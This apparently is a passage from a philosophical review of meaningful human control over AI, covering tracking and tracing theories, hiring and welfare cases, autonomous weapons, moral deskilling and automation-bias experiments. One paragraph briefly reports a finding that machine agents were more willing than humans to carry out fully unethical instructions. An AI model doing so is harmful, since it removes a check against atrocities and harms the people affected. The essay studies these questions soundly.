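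Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also offer a simple priority rule, quoted in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025). The car should respond to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it should respond to the most proximal. In their example, Lucy is being driven home and decides to take the wheel, and the car lets her. A few minutes later, it detects that she isn't slowing down for an obstruction and takes back control to prevent a crash, because her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distal aim of safety.

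### Four properties, applied to hiring

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the AI stays within it.
2. The humans and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the context and each other's abilities.
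3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The term "domain" in the first property comes from the car industry, where it means the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as certain kinds of road. The moral version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but its acceptable use is to drive nails.

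One of the two test cases is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to an employer's questions, and software scores their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice as signs of traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The software learned this from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them. The employer hopes to save money and hire a more diverse staff.

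To define the moral domain, the employer would have to say which reasons matter here. It wants less discrimination and perhaps more applicants, while the applicants want some control over how they present themselves. These aims can conflict, and working through them might lead the employer to conclude that it shouldn't score faces at all. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly allow for a decision not to use AI.

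The second property requires applicants, employer and software to share the same idea of "competence", though teamwork in one job may look quite different from teamwork in another. The software's standard comes from old performance reviews. If past managers undervalued some of their staff, the scores may repeat the error, despite the employer's hopes for diversity. The software could also treat tone of voice as a sign of competence, just as the image classifier treated snow as a sign of a wolf.

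For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that responsibility must not exceed authority, and authority must not exceed ability. The employer has plenty of authority, since it sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, but much less ability, because it can't tell why anyone passed or failed. A manager who merely signs off on the recommendations has the same problem, even with the final say. Under the broad conception, it would also matter whether the manager was inclined to look any further.

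The links in the fourth property run both ways. Whoever sets the pass mark should realise at the time that they are turning people away. If a rejected applicant complains, the company should be able to find out who chose the pass mark, the training data and the software. An explanation that connects what the applicant did in the interview to what the job needs would help with both.

As described, the system would do badly on most of this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and each comes in degrees. They don't say in general how much of each is enough, so an employer could make real improvements and still not know whether it had meaningful control.

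### Which reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, often understood as a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida, for example, takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Work on tracking tends to concern something like motivating reasons. The distance scale, for instance, includes intentions and plans.

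Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theory owes much of its appeal to accounts of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, namely the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will produce it, but can't respond to the fact that stopping would make their life better. If that is why they lack control, control must consist in responding to normative reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* takes the same view, and the same argument counted against the doctor who penalises smokers. The distance scale still applies, since both motivating and normative reasons can be proximal or distal.

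The argument is convincing about addiction, but it runs into a problem in the case of the commander who launches an unlawful attack. Civilian lives count against the attack whatever she thinks of them, and her weapon doesn't respond to that. On the normative reading, tracking fails, so the weapon would not be under meaningful human control even though it did exactly what she wanted.

Kozlovski raises a related worry with the example of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons seem to be against the trip, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. One reply is that people's freedom to make their own mistakes is itself a normative reason. Kozlovski suggests that the moral domain could simply exclude a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

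Veluwenkamp has another argument, which concerns responsibility. It has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important role in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play this role.

An agent-neutral reason makes no essential reference to the person who has it. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger who would be just as pleased would be equally good. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the operator of a car and its designer have the same reasons, so we can't work out which of them controls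 the car from the fact that it tracks those reasons. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory, as its supporters first defended it, is incompatible with utilitarianism and many similar views.

A supporter could reject those views, but that is a large commitment for a theory of control. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then need a new justification for the theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. This seems the best option, and it also helps with the commander. Her weapon is outside meaningful human control, but the attack still traces back to her, so she is still to blame, as the indifferent doctor is.

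### When reasons don't settle the choice

Even if we knew which reasons count, they might not determine a single best option. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and it probably wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

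Kozlovski's main example is a mutiny, perhaps over unpaid wages, in which the commanding officer could negotiate with the soldiers or punish them. Justice may conflict with expedience, and deterrence with reconciliation. A decision-support system could give each consideration a weight and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski thinks the result would be absurd because no such weights exist. Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, because those reasons don't settle the matter. A moral domain excludes some reasons, but those that remain may present the same difficulty.

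Kozlovski also objects that the distance scale would need an invented unit of measurement. This seems partly unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio care only about the order of reasons. But ranking them this way doesn't help the officer much, since justice and reconciliation are both distal and neither is obviously further away.

Tracing has a similar problem. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another when the reasons don't settle who should have it. The system reports that the first patient is younger. That may be a good reason, but there are also good reasons to choose the second patient, so the age difference doesn't explain the choice. The doctor can't properly answer for the decision. She may also be slower to contest it, because the recommendation isn't clearly wrong.

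Supporters of the theory have a partial reply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for sufficient responsiveness to reasons, and a system might achieve that by avoiding every option the reasons rule out. Choosing either patient would then be acceptable. But someone still has to choose, and a system that always favours the younger patient is following a policy that perhaps nobody adopted. One of Kozlovski's suggestions is that the system detect such cases and pass them to a human. This seems right where the stakes are high, but if Kozlovski is correct about how common these cases are, the human will have many to decide.

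### A thermostat under control

Wood uses his office thermostat to argue that the theory requires too much. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and it runs the heating and air conditioning to maintain that temperature. One day he is expecting a colleague with a medical condition who may fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood now has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to it. It seems very strange to conclude from this that he doesn't control his thermostat.

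To answer the objection that a thermostat is too simple to count, Wood imagines a "smart" one that uses machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. He wears a thick sweater on the day of the visit, so it cools the room. Wood holds that the thermostat was under meaningful human control, and that he failed in his duty to his colleague, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning and forgot to. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air doesn't control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and uses it with gross negligence.

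Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that their condition applies to the whole system, which includes Wood. If he remembers his colleague and turns up the heat, the system has tracked his moral reason. This answer works for the ordinary thermostat, but not for the one he can't adjust after the morning. They could also argue that if the commander's weapon tracks her reasons because it responds to the things she cares about, a thermostat that keeps its owner comfortable should meet their condition too.

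The thermostat satisfies tracking under that second answer, but so would almost any tool that does what its user wants. The stricter, normative reading is more demanding, but the thermostat fails it along with the commander's weapon. The best solution is probably to let the demand vary with the setting, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do when they say that a robot in healthcare should respond more to a user's distress than one in a shop. Moral reasons rarely bear on what an office thermostat does, so it can be under good enough control without responding to them. A thermostat on a ward for premature babies would need to be more responsive to such reasons. Wood thinks the theory has a solid philosophical basis, but he would rather secure control through limits that people set in advance.

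### Two verdicts on Lucy's car

Under both the tracking theory and the broad conception, a human presence or a button is not enough for meaningful human control, a system under such control may still do wrong, and a manager who signs off on every recommendation falls short. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, which is close to the ability and inclination in the broad conception. But on their theory these people can be anywhere along the chain, and the person who faces the output may have no influence over it.

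This leads to different verdicts on Lucy, whose car takes the wheel back when she fails to slow down. Suppose its engineers understand its limits and accept responsibility for what it does. On the tracking theory, the car is under meaningful human control at that moment because it is responding to her wish to get home safely and to society's interest in avoiding crashes. On the broad conception, Lucy doesn't have meaningful control over the manoeuvre because she can't override it, however well she reasons. The engineers don't have it either, unless decisions they made long before can count.

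The tracking theory's verdict is more natural here, since hardly anyone would want the car to hit the obstruction. Its advantage is smaller when the reasons conflict and don't settle what to do, as with the fit older patient and the unfit younger one who need the same hospital bed. A system could respond to every relevant reason in that case and still leave open who should get the bed.

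## The ability to reason ethically about an AI output

When the reasons don't settle which of two patients should get a hospital bed, a person has to choose, and on the broad conception that person must be able to reason ethically about the choice. This involves noticing what matters, weighing it and defending the result. It often takes some imagination too, because the options on the screen may not be the only ones.

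### A benefits claim and an air strike

Suppose a welfare office uses software that recommends stopping a woman's payments because she missed two appointments and didn't declare £900. Her file also contains a letter from a hospice. A caseworker who reasons ethically will notice the letter and wonder whether it explains the missed appointments, and whether the £900 came from a relative to pay for a funeral. She will also notice that two children depend on the payments. She must weigh the family's hardship against fairness to claimants who followed the rules and the office's duty to spend public money properly. The software offers only "stop" and "continue", but she could phone the woman or postpone the decision for a month. She should be able to explain her choice to the woman, her manager, and the next claimant who misses two appointments and gets a different answer.

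The closest military equivalent is the judgment of proportionality, which is whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark points out that the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit for measuring a human life against a military objective. Even so, some attacks would plainly be excessive, such as killing forty people in a market to destroy one lorry.

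DiNapoli describes an armed drone whose software follows the laws of war. It is tracking a group of enemy fighters through a crowded street towards a known command post. The drone waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing the fighters and several civilians nearby. The group would have reached a clearing with no civilians one block later. DiNapoli thinks the strike may well have been lawful, but asks whether a human would have waited for the clearing.

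Someone who only compared the harm and the advantage of firing now might never think about the next block. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because if waiting carried no risk of losing the fighters, the legal duty to take feasible precautions would arguably have required it. A programmer could add a rule for that. The harder problem is that nobody can write a rule for every feature that might turn out to matter.

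*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) illustrates this with "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has a lawful target in his sights but the enemy is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Wood and Rebera argue that such a sight can stop a person who wasn't looking for it, whereas nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. They take no position on whether it would be wrong to shoot.

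They also argue that AI systems can't have such insights, which is harder to accept. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice that included moral reasons influenced people's moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people. Software that can produce persuasive moral reasons can presumably also point out that a target is taking a bath. Van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, suggests using machines roughly this way, to recognise morally sensitive situations and leave the decisions to people. That could help a tired operator, but the operator may stop looking for problems the software hasn't flagged.

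Ethical reasoning can be quick. Wood and Rebera follow Aristotle in holding that people of good character usually see what a situation calls for, and work through rules only when that is unclear. An experienced caseworker may know within seconds that something is wrong with a recommendation. Her judgment fits the broad conception as long as she can later give reasons that others can examine, even if she can't turn them into a general rule.

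### Schwarz's argument

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people who work with AI-enabled weapons can exercise moral agency adequately. The argument of Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), runs roughly as follows:

1. Morally meaningful control over a lethal decision requires moral agency, which in this setting only humans can exercise.
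2. To exercise it, people must see themselves as answerable to others, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and decide by a process that is their own, without duress or undue influence.
3. Technology is not a neutral tool. It shapes how people see a situation and what they do about it.
4. AI-enabled targeting weakens the capacities in premise 2, because it encourages automatic thinking, hides information that people need, and leaves them too little time.
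5. Therefore, the human who remains in the system can't exercise moral agency adequately.

Schwarz is "doubtful" that humans can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires. But she thinks meaningful human control is still useful as a legal concept, because it secures at least a minimum of human involvement.

Arkin and his critics, discussed below, also disagree about the first premise. The second comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. The tracking theory builds on the same account and treats the machine as part of the mechanism behind a decision. Schwarz worries that such a mechanism no longer belongs to the human. Her premise is plausible, but it leaves open how much knowledge or independence is enough. Soldiers have always acted on partial information and under orders. If that rules out moral agency, hardly anyone in a war has ever had it, with or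 without AI.

#### Is technology a neutral tool?

Schwarz argues that the available technology also affects which actions people consider and how they justify them. She rejects the view that a tank or a rifle simply serves its user's purposes, so that the user stays in charge and bears the responsibility. For example, she cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's work on drone crews. Once the technology has framed a scene, the crew interpret ambiguous information to fit the frame and ignore the gaps.

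Experiments with civilian software support a modest version of this premise. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues in which people delegated tasks to machines. Participants asked for more dishonesty when they could set a high-level goal or supply training examples than when they had to specify each action. The interface changed what people were willing to ask for, which shouldn't happen if tools are neutral.

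But a tool can influence its users without taking control away from them, and the influence may be good. A form that makes the caseworker write down who else depends on a payment would improve her thinking. The premise that no technology is neutral also applies to rifles as much as to AI, so Schwarz's argument depends on AI being worse in degree. She does say that the problem will become much more pronounced. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), by contrast, describes AI as the latest step in a long trend, from artillery through strategic bombing to precision missiles, that has moved those who use force further from its consequences. On this account, AI speeds up the trend but doesn't fundamentally alter the moral structure.

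#### Thinking, knowing and having time

Most of the argument rests on the fourth premise, which combines three claims of unequal strength.

Schwarz bases the claim about thinking on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between deliberative and automatic reasoning. People use automatic reasoning for routine matters, and it tends to suppress doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. Schwarz argues that people fall back on it when they work with fast computer systems, partly because of automation bias. They also tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert with intentions of its own, and themselves as novices.

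These are tendencies, and Schwarz grants that training and experience might overcome them. The claim also seems to assume that fast moral judgment is poor judgment, which Wood and Rebera deny. But their reply works only for people whose quick reactions come from long practice with similar cases. A novice who reacts quickly is probably just guessing or agreeing with the output.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, participants were less swayed by AI recommendations that came without an explanation. Explanations are a standard remedy for opacity, so the remedy may increase the AI's influence over the person who is supposed to check it. That influence may be appropriate, since good reasons ought to persuade a good reasoner. This depends largely on whether explanations help people tell good reasons from bad ones or only make them agree more often.

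To illustrate the claim about knowledge, Schwarz compares a human commander with an AI system, each proposing a strike that would put people with darker skin at greater risk. An operator probably knows something about the commander's background and prejudices, and so has some basis for objecting. But the AI system's bias may lie in training data that the operator has never seen.

Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque AI systems responsibly. An animal handler can't read an animal's mind but learns from subtle cues what it is about to do, and an operator can get to know a system in a similar way. DiNapoli adds that Kepler understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why, and that extensive testing can give people the same sort of understanding of an AI system. Both arguments seem right for systems that stay the same. But Schwarz points out that AI systems need frequent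 software updates, which can prevent operators from forming a reliable picture of how they behave. Wood and Rebera accept part of this, saying that rapid retraining may leave no time for a full review and that anyone without a minimal understanding of an opaque system shouldn't deploy it.

Ethical reasoning takes time, but some defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, complete their task within seconds. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than manual processes. Schwarz argues that even when a system only makes recommendations, its predictions create a sense of urgency that pushes people to act instead of deliberate.

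This claim is very convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles, which often raises few moral questions. It is weaker for a planned attack on a building, which staff may prepare over days, and weaker still for a benefits decision. Speed is also partly a design choice. Enemark suggests limiting how fast the AI processes information so that it doesn't overwhelm the people working with it. Armies that fear a faster enemy may be reluctant to do that, but welfare offices don't have that reason to avoid it.

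AI can also support ethical reasoning by leaving people with more time to think. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might hand the interception of incoming missiles to an opaque system and save her judgment for other decisions. This only works if she recognises her limits before she reaches them, and exhausted people are often bad at noticing that they are exhausted.

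Schwarz's conclusion therefore holds for some arrangements. An operator with little practice probably can't reason adequately about the recommendations of a system that is fast, opaque and frequently changing. But the argument doesn't show that this must be true of every AI system used in targeting.

#### The conductor's reply

DiNapoli replies more directly to people who think human control is impossible, citing a shorter piece that Schwarz published in 2018. He takes their main argument to be that machines process more data, and faster, than any human can. He says it would be a mistake to conclude from this that humans can't control them. A human controller doesn't have to repeat everything the machine has done, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument to keep an orchestra in time.

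The conductor analogy is a good reply to the view that an overseer must be able to reproduce the machine's analysis. The caseworker can see that a hospice letter matters without checking ten thousand other files. But Schwarz's 2021 argument is mostly about whether the operator knows enough to judge the output. A conductor knows the score, has rehearsed with the players, and can hear a wrong note. An operator who sees only a marked target and a confidence score is more like a conductor who hears only the final chord. DiNapoli would presumably agree, since his definition requires the human to understand outcomes as well as shape them.

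Conductors have usually played an instrument for years. If this helped them learn to hear wrong notes, people who oversee an AI may need similar experience making the kinds of decisions they oversee.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made this worry central to the debate. Sociologists speak of "deskilling" when machines take over work that once required skill, as automated tools did with much of what machinists used to do. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that the same could happen to moral skills:

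1. People acquire moral skills by repeatedly making moral decisions and learning from the results.
2. Increasingly automated warfare takes many of those decisions away from soldiers.
3. Supervising a machine's decisions exercises a much narrower set of skills than making them.
4. So soldiers may lose these skills, or never acquire them, even if a human stays on the loop.

Vallor gives the example of software that detects an attack on a government network and asks a human supervisor for permission to strike back. Vallor says the supervisor deserves the authority to overrule the software only if they have become an expert by making the same or similar decisions. But if the software makes all of those decisions, it is hard to see how future supervisors will gain that expertise.

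Vallor distinguishes moral skill from virtue. Skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, because someone may know how to act well but do so unreliably or only for selfish reasons. The broad conception similarly requires inclination as well as ability. Vallor also thinks losing moral skills would be regrettable even if machines made the decisions just as well. We value handmade objects partly because a person had the skill to make them, and Vallor considers moral skills far more valuable than craft skills.

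The third premise depends on how people supervise. A caseworker who reads every file and writes her own decision before seeing the recommendation still gets the practice, while one who clears two hundred recommendations a day does not. It is also unclear how specialised moral skill is. People learn about fairness and mercy from their families and friends, and some of that probably carries over to a welfare office, but it probably carries over less well to proportionality, which has few equivalents in ordinary life.

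Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that technology could cause ethical deskilling but argues, against Vallor, that it is more likely to come from changes in what institutions are able to do than from individuals' failure to develop the right traits. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, also questions whether deskilling is an appropriate concept for analysing autonomous weapons. The disagreement over where the problem lies affects the choice of remedy. If it lies in the individual, more practice should help, but a well-trained caseworker can do little if her office has abolished the procedure for hearing a claimant's side.

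Evidence of moral deskilling is still limited. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature consists of conceptual and narrative reviews. One of the few empirical studies, a 2023 classroom study, found a modest effect consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work. The usual examples of deskilling, including machinists, nurses and military snipers, mainly concern technical skill, and we can't assume that moral skill decays in the same way. The experiments on AI and moral choice don't provide the missing evidence either. The conformity study measured how far advice moved people's judgments, not whether they had become worse at judging. Köbis and colleagues showed that the form of delegation affects what people request, but not that delegating weakens their morals over time.

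A better test would follow two groups of caseworkers for a year, with only one group using AI recommendations. Both groups would then decide the same difficult cases without AI. Assessors who didn't know which group each person belonged to would judge what the caseworkers had noticed, how they had weighed it, and how well they could defend their decisions.

Some evidence suggests that people can improve their ethical reasoning. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of structured exercises for people involved in overseeing AI, and reports more engagement and better moral reasoning among participants. Three pilots can't establish whether the improvement lasts or affects decisions at work. Vallor doubts that war games and simulations have enough moral gravity to produce real virtue, and would prefer to limit automation to tasks that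 humans do intolerably badly, leaving plenty of other decisions for people to practise on. AI could also draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of the battlefield, or give them feedback on their own patterns of decision. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), Vallor warns that market and cultural forces aren't pushing technology towards such uses.

### Would machines do better?

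The roboticist Ronald Arkin questions whether human moral judgment deserves this much protection. In work from 2009 and 2010, which Vallor discusses, he argued that soldiers often reason badly under the stress of battle and that machines might follow the laws of war better. Robots don't feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and they don't get lazy. Arkin expected them eventually to make fewer errors than even the best-trained soldiers.

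Many critics used to argue that machines would never be able to apply the law properly. Enemark still says that a machine can't comply with proportionality, because it can only compute and proportionality requires contextual judgment. DiNapoli, who also wants humans to keep control, thinks this is a poor argument. He finds it easy to imagine AI that considers more factors than a human could, more quickly and more accurately, and he points out that a machine is never tired, hungry or bored. A case for human control that depends on what machines can't do will get weaker as they improve.

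Enemark also objects that Arkin's comparison judges machines against humans' record, not against what better-trained humans might achieve, so if soldiers behaved worse in future, we would have to tolerate worse machines too. Enemark adds that weapons that cause fewer wrongful deaths in each attack could still cause more overall if they made wars more frequent or quicker to escalate. A machine that stays calm may also be more likely to obey unethical orders. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Köbis and colleagues found that machine agents were substantially more willing than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. An army that replaced its soldiers with such machines would lose the people who might refuse an order to commit an atrocity.

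All of these replies concern outcomes, and better evidence could in principle overturn them. But the argument from human moral agency holds that a decision over someone's life requires a human moral agent, whatever the error rate. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, uses this argument to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. DiNapoli says that humans must be involved on one side of a war to recognise the humanity of the other. He also quotes Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war impose a duty to consider deliberately the lives an attack may take, rather than prescribing a calculation. If Asaro is right, even a machine that always gave the correct answer would not fulfil this duty.

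Insisting on a human agent whatever the error rate can mean accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose, to use invented figures, that human-controlled strikes wrongly kill ten civilians per hundred attacks and autonomous ones would kill four. Requiring a human agent would then mean six more deaths per hundred attacks, and the families of those six might reasonably ask what they gained from a human having considered the matter. It is more plausible to give human agency great but not unlimited weight. Vallor seems to hold a view of this kind, saying that fewer civilian casualties must count in any moral assessment but can't be the only consideration.

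The dispute also depends on the type of decision. An error rate makes sense only if people agree on what counts as an error. Everyone agrees that it is wrong to mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher, and Arkin's case is strong there, because ethical reasoning adds little to seeing accurately. For proportionality, or the choice between two patients who need the same bed, people agree about the extreme cases but not those in the middle, so no test could show that a machine gets the middle cases right more often. People can still ask that the choice be made by someone who can answer for it.

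Arkin's comparison is also between a machine alone and a human alone, whereas under the broad conception they usually work together. Whether the human's overrides then improve the results is a separate empirical question.

### Good reasoning, or only reasoning?

Arkin's description of frightened and angry soldiers raises the question of whether any ethical reasoning is enough for meaningful control. If it were, meaningful control would be very easy to achieve. An operator who thinks "the computer is never wrong, so this must be justified" has reasoned, and so has someone who invents an excuse for what they already wanted to do, but neither has really considered the case.

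Requiring a person to reach the right moral conclusion would be too strict a test of control, because whether they had control would then depend on moral questions that competent people dispute. DiNapoli observes that moral views differ even within a single military unit. If two officers weighed the same strike with equal care, and one approved it while the other did not, it would be odd to say that only one of them had been in control.

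The definition is best understood as requiring competence. The person must notice what a conscientious person in the same role would notice, give no weight to plainly irrelevant features, consider the obvious alternatives, and give reasons that others can examine. Medicine uses a similar standard, under which a doctor can make a wrong diagnosis without being negligent. People will disagree about some cases, such as the doctor who penalises smokers, but an operator who blindly trusts the computer does not meet the standard.

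On this reading, the stress Arkin describes can temporarily remove the ability. A soldier too frightened to notice who is in front of him lacks it at that moment, even if he would reason well on another day. In similar cases, Wood and Rebera recommend that someone who is merely exhausted wait if possible, remarking that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". They would keep opaque systems away from commanders who lack the character to recognise their own limits.

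## The inclination to use one's own judgment

A soldier who is calm and well rested can see that a recommendation is wrong and still let it pass. So can the caseworker whose file contains the letter from the hospice. Suppose she notices the letter, realises that it explains the missed appointments, and could defend continuing the payments, but clicks "stop" anyway. She is able to reason ethically about the case, and has done so, but she lacks the inclination to act on her conclusion.

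The inclination to use one's own judgment is a disposition that shows across many cases, so a single case is poor evidence of it. Someone who has it can still agree with the software. A doctor who changes her mind because the software spotted something she missed has used her judgment, but to an observer she looks just like a doctor who gave in. This makes many experiments on the subject hard to interpret.

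### Why someone might click "stop"

The caseworker may assume that the software has already allowed for the letter. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite other evidence, or to miss what the system failed to flag. Researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows wrong advice, as the caseworker would by clicking "stop", and an error of omission when someone overlooks a problem that the system didn't raise (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

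A person may also accept the software's answer because she has 180 more files to clear before five o'clock. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which explains over-reliance on machines as a problem of limited attention. On this account, a busy person can over-rely on software without particularly trusting it, because her attention is on something else.

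Her trust may also have a good basis. If the software has been right four hundred times in a row, she has reason to expect it to be right again. People trust accurate machine advisers more than inaccurate ones, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. The danger is that a good record in ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the software will handle a case with a hospice letter in it.

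The remaining causes come from the caseworker's workplace. Her manager may want fewer claimants by the end of the quarter. The caseworker may also fear blame. If she continues the payments and the woman turns out to have lied, the mistake will be attributed to her, but if she wrongly stops them, she can say she followed the software's advice.

These causes can occur together, but they call for different remedies. A course on automation bias won't help someone who is afraid of her manager. One could try to tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time, such as giving her twenty files instead of two hundred, or letting her decide without her manager seeing the result.

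### More capable, less moral

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, studied how people treat an AI that advises on moral choices. Their 428 participants played drone operators in an online simulation. Some had to bring down a terrorist's drone over a populated area, the problem that Christen and colleagues later developed into the case of the kindergarten party. Others had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory and could reach only one location in time. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options, such as these (the last column multiplies the two before it):

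| Location | People there | Chance of rescuing them | Expected number rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 83% | 28.2 |
| B | 87 | 51% | 44.4 |
| C | 92 | 48% | 44.2 |

Location A offers the best chance of rescuing anybody, but B would save about 16 more people on average. Each participant faced four such problems with a human expert and four with an AI. Both experts followed a script. They recommended the surest option half the time and the option with the best expected result the other half, and they never gave plainly bad advice.

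Participants thought the AI more capable than the human expert (5.66 versus 5.15 on the trust scale) and trusted it slightly more overall (5.36 versus 5.11). They placed more moral trust in the human (5.00 versus 4.46), and many said that words like "sincere" didn't apply to an AI. They rated the human expert's moral responsibility for the harm at 4.39 on a seven-point scale and the AI's at 2.64, with the AI's programmer and seller in between.

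People relied on the AI and the human expert about equally in the first two problems, but by the fourth, 38% rejected the AI's suggestion and 43% rejected the human's. So people will take moral advice from something they barely regard as a moral agent if they think it is good at the job.

This doesn't show that participants lacked the inclination to use their own judgment. They rejected 38% of the adviser's suggestions, so they weren't obeying blindly, and since none of the advice was bad, following it was no mistake. Their trust in the expert and reliance on the expert's advice did not differ significantly between being in the loop, where the expert advised and the participant decided, and being on the loop, where the expert decided and the participant could veto. This result is more useful for the debate about control. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the two arrangements were too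 alike, because participants in both had to opt out of a default and knew that they were fully responsible.

### Giving up a correct answer

An experiment can detect errors of commission only if some of the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

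Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI: 20% among those with the least, 25% in the middle, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The differences are modest, and these figures include people who changed their answer because the advice was right.

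*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight pictures in turn, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, and the instructions reminded participants that errors could kill children. In fact, the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

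When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing at random. When the robot agreed, participants nearly always kept their answer and became about 16 points more confident in it, though the robot's agreement didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

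Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants certainly trusted the robot too much. But it isn't clear that they failed to use their judgment. Suppose you are right 70% of the time and believe that the robot, judging independently, is right 80% of the time. There are only two possible answers, so when you disagree, one of you is right. The probability that you are right and the robot is wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The robot is therefore right in 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, of your disagreements, so you are more likely to be right if you switch to its answer.

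Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They couldn't check the answers, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them which answers were correct. They disagreed with the robot in about six of twelve trials, which isn't very suspicious, since one would expect four or five disagreements with the accuracies in the example. False information about the robot seems to have been at least as much of a problem as a lack of inclination to use their own judgment.

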